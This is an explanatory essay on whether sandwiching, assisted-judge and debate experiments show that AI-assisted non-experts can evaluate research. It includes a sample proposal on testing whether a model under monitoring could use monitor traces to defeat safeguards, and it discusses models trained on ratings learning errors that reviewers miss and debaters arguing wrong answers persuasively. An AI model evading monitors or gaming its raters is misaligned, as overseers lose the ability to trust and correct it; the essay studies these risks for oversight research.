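# Do results from sandwiching and assisted-judge experiments carry over to evaluating open-ended research?

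## The question, the experiments and the argument for transfer

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which non-experts answer hard questions with help from an AI system, and the experimenters compare their accuracy with that of experts. The best-known experiments used reading-comprehension and exam questions that already had answer keys. Research is harder to judge because a proposal or paper has no answer key, its conclusion may depend on a long chain of reasoning, and experts disagree about what makes it good. It is an open question whether success on questions with answer keys is a reason to trust AI-assisted non-experts to evaluate research.

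The question has become practical because AI systems now draft research faster than experienced people can read it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 draft 80 proposals for each research question. Automated grading cut the 80 to 20, and an AI agent, with some human guidance, picked the three that human raters saw. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question. For every batch of five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 discussing disagreements in pairs. That comes to ten researcher-hours for fifteen proposals of 200 to 250 words, or 40 minutes a proposal. At that rate, rating all 3,600 drafts for the final 45 questions would have taken 2,400 hours. Using one rater and skipping the discussion would cut the time to about six minutes a proposal,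 but a full paper would take longer to check than these very short documents.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute point out that volume alone can cause harm, because reviewers under pressure to get through large quantities of AI-written work will probably catch fewer of its mistakes. Their subject is alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. AI systems already do some of this research. For example, Anthropic has had its model Claude autonomously train other models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. Even so, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

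Ratings of research can be used to decide which proposals get staff and computing time. Developers can also use them to train a model, rewarding it for work that raters approve of so that it learns to produce more. Experts have little time for either kind of rating, while less experienced people are easier to find. An appealing solution is the assisted judge, a person who evaluates work with help from an AI system (the assistant), which may or may not be the system that produced the work. Checking something is often easier than producing it, which gives some hope that this could work. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claims that checking is also easier for academic research, including alignment research.

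### Sandwiching

The experimental design goes back to Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, written while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her opening example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training text covered a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough for it to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when asked about an illness, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. It was not obvious how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, or tell whether they had.

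Cotra proposed studying the problem by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. None of her examples was a multiple-choice test. In one, people who cannot program try to train a coding model to the standard that expert software engineers would reach. In another, people who know very little economics or physics do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields. In a third, people who barely know French, or have only a dictionary, train a model to translate between French and English. She suggested helping such people with models that explain technical terms, find and summarise relevant papers, or explain their own choices in simpler language. She also suggested splitting a problem among many people and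 training the human workers better.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a protocol with three parties:

- The non-expert participants understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some knowledge or skill without which they cannot do it reliably.
- The model has most or all of what the task requires, but does not reliably put it to use when asked.
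- The expert evaluators can do the task and judge it, and they stay out of the way until the end.

The work has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to get good performance out of the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have already written. They stop once they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the model's behaviour with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats this with different versions of the oversight method. It ends with a judgement about whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

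For medical advice, people without clinical training would carry out the inner loop by prompting or training a model until it gave only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. They might ask the model about the same problem in many different ways and accept only answers that recur with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians would then grade the outcome. Bowman and colleagues offer this technique as an illustration and do not promise that it would work.

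The design keeps experts out to imitate a future in which AI systems outperform the best specialists and people have no expert to consult. In the experiment, unlike in that future, someone can still find the mistakes afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their first trial. Participants could only converse with the model, not retrain it, and existing test answers replaced the experts. These answers served as an answer key, a record of correct answers that experimenters fix beforehand and use to score judges. Using an answer key made the experiment far cheaper to run, but it also limited the choice of tasks to those that have one.

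### An exam question and a research proposal

A research artifact is any product of research that someone can evaluate, such as a proposal, an experimental design, an analysis, a paper or a safety assessment. The table shows a short proposal beside a question from MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used. The proposal is condensed from one of the drafts that Baig and colleagues gave to their raters. It concerns tests of whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system tried to defeat them.

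| | Exam question | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Why did Weber say that all knowledge is "value-relevant"? (A) Sociologists like putting a value on theories. (B) Knowledge is about people and their values. (C) Theorists see the world in terms of their own values. (D) Attempts at knowledge are always valuable. | Testers who attack the safeguards get a written specification. A model running inside them can also notice delays and traces of the monitoring system. Does the extra information help an attacker? Build a monitored coding task and compare three attackers: one with the specification alone, one that also has transcripts of its earlier runs, and one that also has the true settings. |
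| What the judge must give | One letter | A score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time, experienced researcher) |
| What settles the matter | The answer key: C | No record fixed beforehand; other researchers' scores are the nearest thing |

Someone who has never read Weber needs one fact to answer the exam question, whereas someone evaluating the proposal has to judge whether comparing the three attackers isolates the value of the extra information, whether somebody has already done this, and whether the result would change what anyone does about safeguards. The draft includes a warning about its hardest part, which is that a real attacker would pick up evidence gradually, while the experiment provides a batch of transcripts. It adds a live version of the test as a check, but a judge still has to decide whether that is enough.

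Longer proposals can go wrong in more places. The machine-learning proposals in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) run to about 1,050 words and set out an experiment's data, procedure, controls and metrics. The judge also sees the hypothesis and the research question, and has to say which of two designs is more methodologically sound. A design may be unsound because a second factor changes along with the one under study, the metric does not match the claim, one method gets more tuning than its rival, or test data leaks into training. Ebadian and colleagues call this kind of judgment a scalable-oversight problem because, as AI systems propose and review more of the experiments, oversight depends increasingly on whether someone can tell that a design would give valid evidence for its claim.

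### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Cotra called tasks like giving health advice "fuzzy", meaning that no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule supplies an adequate training signal for them. She contrasted them with the board game Go, where the rules provide an adequate signal by determining who won, even though AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good.

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones by how people evaluate the result. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. A fuzzy task can still be easy. People recognise buses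 in pictures without trouble, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Asking more judges helps with random errors but not with systematic ones, because the judges share the same mistake. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence.

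They pick out two such tasks in alignment research as especially important. The first is judging how well substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, predict how a powerful AI system would really behave, since researchers cannot safely put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. The second is combining many results into one estimate of risk. Ten papers that all rely on the same unproven assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and the shared assumption may be hard to see.

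In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the field. He thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. The two accounts are compatible because an experiment can have parts that are clearly right or wrong, such as whether the code computes the stated metric, and a conclusion that takes judgment to assess. An assisted judge might do well on the code and badly on the conclusion.

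### The argument in six premises

A result transfers if it holds on a different kind of task from the one that produced it. This section reconstructs the argument for transfer to research by collecting what someone would have to believe to move from the question-answering experiments to trusting assisted judges of research. The argument is not any one author's stated position.

1. Assisted non-experts came near expert accuracy on question answering. Bowman and colleagues supply the best-known result, in which people with a chat assistant did better than they had unaided and better than the model alone. A convenient measure is the gap closed, the share of the distance between unaided non-experts and experts that assistance removes: (assisted − unaided) ÷ (expert − unaided). If unaided people score 50%, experts 90% and assisted people 80%, assistance has closed three quarters of the gap.

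2. They did so by evaluating claims. A judge can also get a question right through deference, which means adopting the assistant's answer without evaluating the grounds for it. A judge who always defers is exactly as accurate as the assistant and offers no protection when the assistant is wrong.

3. Research has a standard that can play the part of expert accuracy. To say that a judge of proposals came near the experts, somebody must be able to say which judgments were correct, or at least better, and on what authority.

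4. What works for short answers works for long reasoning. One bad step can undo a paper whose other steps are all sound, and an assisted judge has to find that step or understand why it matters when the assistant points to it.

5. The assistant knows what the judge lacks about research quality and conveys it. With an exam question the missing piece may be a definition. With a proposal it may be a sense of which experiments are worth running, and the assistant must both have that sense and get it across to a person who does not.

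6. The result survives when work is produced to win the judge's approval. Nobody wrote the exam questions to please the people answering them. A model that developers train on judges' ratings will learn whatever earns high ratings, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that the errors left in its work will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The name for this influence is optimisation pressure. Selection exerts it too, for instance when a laboratory keeps the three best-rated drafts out of 80.

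If all six hold, assisted non-experts can judge research artifacts nearly as well as experts, and developers can use their ratings both to choose research and to train the systems that produce it. Judges who fall well short of experts could still help a laboratory that only wants to throw out the worst proposals, provided they do better than chance and seldom discard good work. Training on the ratings requires the most accurate judges, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever they reward.

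## How close assisted non-experts came to experts on question answering

The first premise, that assisted non-experts came near expert accuracy, rests mostly on a trial that Bowman and colleagues published in November 2022. Their assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Its answers drew on broad knowledge but were often wrong, as sandwiching requires.

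One task used MMLU, whose questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that is also used in debate experiments, where two sides argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Each text is about 5,000 words long and would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. They could only skim or search the text, while the assistant had all of it in the chat.

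Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. They could ask the assistant whatever they liked and could reset the conversation. They gave a confidence level with each answer and then saw the correct one. Seeing the answers seems to have taught them little, since their assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the questions. Any practice effect would have favoured the unaided round, which came last.

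| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided individuals | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted individuals | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert estimate | 90% | 93.5% |
| Gap closed by individuals | 55% | 63% |
| Gap closed by votes | 50% | 83% |

Each vote combines four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident answers. The experimenters got the model's best result by having it write out its reasoning 20 times and keeping the version that an automatic scorer rated highest.

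On MMLU, individuals gained 18.2 of a possible 32.8 points, closing 55% of the gap. For votes, the gap is measured from the unaided vote, because pooling answers helps even without an assistant. With only 100 questions in each condition, the MMLU vote's 12-point gain has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large. The QuALITY vote's 36-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

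Assisted individuals therefore closed a little over half of the gap to experts. On MMLU, they missed one question in four, compared with an estimated one in ten for experts. Copying the model's best answers would have closed only 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY, so people improved on the model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and concluded that part of this improvement probably came from knowledge the participants already had.

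### Who the experts were

Neither expert figure comes from specialists answering the trial's questions. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated the MMLU figure from the 95th-percentile scores of real exam candidates where these were available, and otherwise made educated guesses. The 95th-percentile score on US medical licensing exams, for example, is about 87%. The estimates averaged 89.8%, which represents a hypothetical group with a top candidate for each of 57 subjects.

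The share of the gap closed also depends on how well the non-experts score without assistance. The crowd workers whom Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 34.5% on MMLU, far below the 57.2% of Bowman and colleagues' participants. Measured from the crowd workers' score, the same assisted accuracy of 75.4% would close 74% of the gap instead of 55%. A laboratory may therefore report closing a large share of the gap simply because its participants had lower starting scores.

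The experts on QuALITY needed no specialist training. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had three people who were new to each text read it without a time limit, and their majority answer was right on 93.5% of 367 questions. Participants in the later trial lacked reading time, and an assistant with access to the whole text could make up for much of that. Participants asked it for quotations and searched the text to check that they were real. The 93.5% is the score of a vote, so it compares best with the assisted vote's 86%. On that comparison, assistance closed 83% of the gap, which is the trial's best result on this measure but also the one that has least to do with expertise.

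Pang and colleagues had also screened the questions. They dropped any that most checkers found ambiguous or unanswerable, or on which no answer won a majority, and kept 6,737 out of 7,620. People evaluating research can't discard every proposal that reviewers disagree about. Even on the screened questions, participants found the assistant less useful when a question was more open to interpretation. When they asked for a story's message, for example, it tended to make things up or rely on weak hints in the text. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. These are the impressions of a handful of people, but judging research also involves a lot of interpretation and long reasoning.

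### Excluded participants and confident errors

On MMLU, one person scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, another person scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Each scored higher alone than the remaining four did by voting with the assistant's help, so anyone recruiting judges would want people like them.

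The exclusions probably make little difference to how much of the gap was closed. If both excluded participants had scored the same with the assistant as without it, including them would put the share closed at about 53% on MMLU and 61% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues worry that removing strong participants makes it harder to notice when an assistant doesn't help at all.

The confident errors are more troubling. On MMLU, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and it was right on 81% of those and wrong on about 16 questions. On QuALITY, it reached the same confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them.

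One question was which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. According to the answer key, it was authoritarian leadership. The participant started fresh conversations and gave the assistant each option as a separate true-or-false statement, which had worked well on other questions. The assistant was inconsistent about which style came last, but it always favoured a democratic or participative style over an authoritarian one, and the participant chose democratic. Repeated questioning can expose an error that a model makes only some of the time, but it helps much less when the model makes the same error every time.

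Confident errors and the exclusions are two of six reasons that Bowman and colleagues give for not relying on their method to oversee more capable systems. A third is that, as described above, the task had an answer key and participants could not retrain the model. Fourth, participants saw the correct answer after each question, which removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Someone who rates research proposals may wait years for such feedback or never get it. Fifth, similar questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained for the task, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike those in training. Finally, participants got only what the model would produce when asked directly, and other ways of extracting its knowledge might have raised their scores.

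### Questions that a web search cannot answer

An assistant can fairly easily supply a missing definition or an unread passage. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues made a harder test, GPQA, which they designed so that skilled people from outside a field would fail even with web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. Skilled non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People with a PhD in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they themselves recognised.

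The non-experts could look up facts, so what they mostly lacked was the background and reasoning ability to use them. In this respect GPQA is closer to research than QuALITY is. Matching the experts can also be a modest achievement, since a judge who did so on GPQA would still get about a third of the questions wrong.

When GPQA came out, the best model scored 39%, between the non-experts and the experts. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), leading models passed the experts' range within about a year. Current scores are usually for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45% on 1 September, and the company has stopped testing new models because scores have levelled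 off near the top. These scores are often shown next to the experts' 65%, but that figure is for the full set. Diamond includes only questions that the expert checkers got right, so the comparison exaggerates the models' lead.

### Assisted people and stronger models

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) later used MMLU questions to compare people assisted by a stronger and a weaker model. The study recruited 650 online workers to answer questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On physics, people scored 55% alone and 84% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 97%. On high-school mathematics, people scored 41% alone and between 70% and 73% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 85%. With Llama-3.1-8b, people scored about the same as the model alone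 in these two subjects. On moral reasoning, GPT-4o made no clear difference to people's scores.

Some of the shortfall arose because Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so people had to rephrase the questions for the model and sometimes left things out. The result also depends on how one tests the model alone. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored about 50% when it could reply only with a letter and 85% when it could write freely. The assisted people would have seemed to beat the lower score easily. Bowman and colleagues' best result for the model alone already included written reasoning, so their comparison does not have this particular weakness. But a new experiment by Recchia and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage over the model. People scored 71% after talking to a model that scored 75% by itself.

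By 2026 there was evidence that assisted non-experts could outscore experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed many hours of work. After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three. They averaged 41% against 31% on one of these and 28% against 22% on another. On the fourth test, the experts scored 33% and the novices 25%.

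Assisted novices outscored experts on most of these tests, closing more than 100% of the gap, so on those tests the first premise holds more strongly than the argument for transfer requires. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts could use the web but not language models, and they might have scored higher with the same models. A more serious problem is that the models alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the test that the experts won, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. Assisted novices most clearly beat the best model on a public exam, by 28% to 21%, but a few participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers ended that part of the data collection early.

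Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the novices with access to models tried to verify the models' output. Yet when assisted novices reported complete confidence in an answer, their average score was only about 45%. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The assisted novices' high scores are good evidence that the models could provide a great deal of accurate information about biology, but much weaker evidence that a novice can tell when such a model is wrong.

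### Sandwiching when the model is above the expert

Once the model outscores the experts, the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that assistance closes no longer measures what the judge contributes. Someone who copied every answer from such a model would also outscore the experts, without understanding the questions. Assisted non-experts then have to be compared with the model alone, which is a much harder test to pass.

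The same judge can improve on a weak model's answers and make a strong model's answers worse. Suppose a judge catches and corrects half of a model's errors, but also wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. If the model is right 66% of the time, about as good as the one in the 2022 trial, the judge gains 17 points and loses about 3, raising accuracy to 80%. If the model is right 96% of the time, the judge gains 2 points and loses almost 5, lowering accuracy to 93%. Good oversight of a strong model therefore requires people to overrule it very rarely and to choose those occasions well.

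One way to choose which cases to leave to people is by the model's own confidence. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the model was more accurate than any form of human rating when its confidence was high, but less accurate than people when its confidence was low. Leaving the low-confidence cases to people can therefore be more accurate than relying on either alone. Most cases were in the high-confidence range, however, so few were left to people. The approach also requires the model to be right about as often as its confidence implies. That was true in these experiments, and the experimenters could confirm it because they knew the correct ratings. Even then, the approach does not catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

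Experimenters can use an older or smaller model that is less capable than the experts. This tests an oversight method under the conditions it was designed for, but doesn't show whether the method works with a stronger model. Alternatively, they can look for tasks on which experts still outperform the model. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old test format obsolete. That format used text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours. One of its suggestions is to accept work that is hard to grade and use settings where people already judge each other, such as the best-paper award at a machine-learning conference.

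That would make the experiments much more like research, but they would no longer have an answer key. An exam's answer key can still show who is right when the model knows more than the experts. For a research proposal, the best standard available is usually the experts' own judgment, and if a model becomes about as good a judge as they are, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

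## What debate adds when the judge lacks facts and when the judge lacks skill

Non-experts can fall short of experts because of hidden information or missing skill. Hidden information means facts that the adviser can see and the judge cannot, and it held back the people who had no time to read the QuALITY stories. Missing skill means reasoning ability or background that a judge lacks even with all the facts in view. This mostly explains why the non-experts who attempted GPQA fell short.

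If information is hidden from the judge, an adviser can show them the right passage. Missing skill is harder to make up for, because the judge may need that skill to follow the adviser's explanation. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from experiments with debate between two AI systems or two people. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

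### One question argued both ways

One QuALITY question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that carries off a group of humans in a science-fiction story. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them.

Under the rules that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) set out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a debate on this question would go as follows:

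1. The judge reads the question and both answers, but not the story, and says how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Two debaters who have read the story write opening statements for the answers assigned to them, without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotation.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities. The debaters then reply in turn.
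4. The judge stops when another round no longer seems worth the small penalty it carries. The last probabilities are the verdict.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) collected real arguments about the alien ship from hired writers for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

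In consultancy nobody makes that reply, because the judge talks to only one adviser, who has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The judge can ask who the masters are, but an adviser defending the bounty hunters will avoid quoting the passage that answers the question. If no contrary evidence appears, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is withholding it.

Quotations matter so much here because the judge can trust their wording. In the later experiments, software checks each quotation against the story and marks it as genuine if it matches word for word. That stops debaters from making up dialogue, but it doesn't show that a quotation supports the debater's argument. In the alien-ship dispute, for example, both sides quoted the same line about the displeased masters. The check also doesn't show what a debater has left out, which is why it helps to have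 an opponent who has read the same story.

### Debates about a hidden story

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 online workers to choose between two answers to a question about a story, which they could look at for 90 seconds. Some also saw excerpts that writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw both the excerpts and written arguments. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments.

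The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments. They also chose the 16 best judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who had the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also had arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. These judges could search the story themselves, so the writers could tell them little that they could not find on their own.

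Michael and colleagues gave judges no direct access to the story and used better debaters, with 12 of their 19 participants coming from New York University's debate team. Judges reached 84% accuracy in debates between people and 74% in consultancies, while seeing only 3.5% of the story in an average debate. When GPT-4 was the adviser, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 repeated its own quotations and supplied less than half as much new evidence per round as people did. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, and judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended the right answer (74%).

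Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive one. Twenty-one people then judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions.

| Experiment | Judge | Adviser | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
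| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the whole story would probably have scored at least 89% on these questions, going by the accuracy of earlier readers. Debate closed 97% of the gap between unaided judges' accuracy and that figure, or 70% of the gap between their accuracy and a perfect score. Either way, this is one of the best results for any form of assisted judging.

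When Khan and colleagues picked more persuasive arguments, an AI judge's verdicts became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Debaters gained more from this selection when they were defending the right answer, while consultants gained more when they were defending the wrong one. This is encouraging for training models through debate, although the researchers only selected among finished arguments and did not train the debaters to win.

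Much of the benefit of debate seems to come from finding the right passages. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge was less accurate with only the arguments than with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with only the quotations. Parrish and colleagues had already found that people benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. Human judges' mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly, and in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to draw the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer.

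Without verified quotations, debate would probably fail when the judge cannot read the story. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Judges of human debates were overconfident, even though 84% of their verdicts were right. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and judges of human debates averaged only −0.89. A judge who says 84% every time and is right 84% of the time would average about −0.63 before the penalty for rounds. Confident mistakes account for much of the difference, since 12% of verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

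Both teams also used only questions that all earlier readers with unlimited time had answered the same way. Their results show how well a judge can recover a fact that careful readers agree on, which is a narrower task than interpreting disputed evidence.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate both when the judge lacked information and when the judge lacked skill. All the debaters and judges were AI models. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, judged. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, everyone saw the same material. GPQA was tested both ways, with only the debaters having an expert's explanation of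 the answer in one version and nobody having it in the other.

On the tasks with a hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and answering without help for every judge except the weakest. But every judge did best when it could read the text. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. One mid-strength judge improved slightly and the other showed no clear change. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when judging debaters as strong as itself.

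Comparing debate with consultancy therefore makes debate look more helpful than it is. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time can easily leave a judge worse off than having no consultant. Anyone deciding whether to give reviewers an AI assistant also needs to know how well the reviewers would do without one.

The transcripts give some idea of why debate helped so little. Kenton and colleagues reviewed 12 logic-puzzle debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. When a judge lacks facts, a debater can solve the problem by supplying the missing passage, but a correct objection helps only if the judge recognises that it is correct.

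Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, because real assistants are not told to defend an answer picked at random. The chat assistant in the 2022 trial worked much the same way, and Recchia and colleagues have tried open consultancy with human judges. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the adviser preferred the right answer 84% of the time. Judges mostly accepted its answer, right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also somewhat more likely to reject right ones.

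### People judging unfamiliar science

Those judges were all AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) drew on 507 human judgments across five experimental conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. Participants chose between two claims, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

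Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. After consultancy, it was essentially unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In another condition, people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that what they learned carried over.

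The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% may overstate how much debate helped, because guessing between two claims gives 50%. The experimenters had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. If everyone in the debate condition had dropped their first opinion and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen by almost nine points, a little over half of the improvement. The 57.6% accuracy is also far below the 88% that people reached in debates about hidden stories. One likely reason is that participants here could not check quotations against a source and had to decide which side sounded more plausible.

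Carro and colleagues say their questions are hard because the content is specialised, not because they require long reasoning. Their participants mostly lacked facts, so the study provides little evidence about judges who lack skill. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and these models probably knew most of the facts already.

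### When a critic makes up for missing skill

Debate can help a judge who already has all the facts, but only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic who could either agree or disagree that the solution was right, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

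The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters a great deal if developers use the verdicts as rewards.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion as evidence. Without a critic, one of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 16% to 31% with a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. When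 a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check that one case, which is easier than assessing the whole program, but the critic's help is useful only if the judge does check it.

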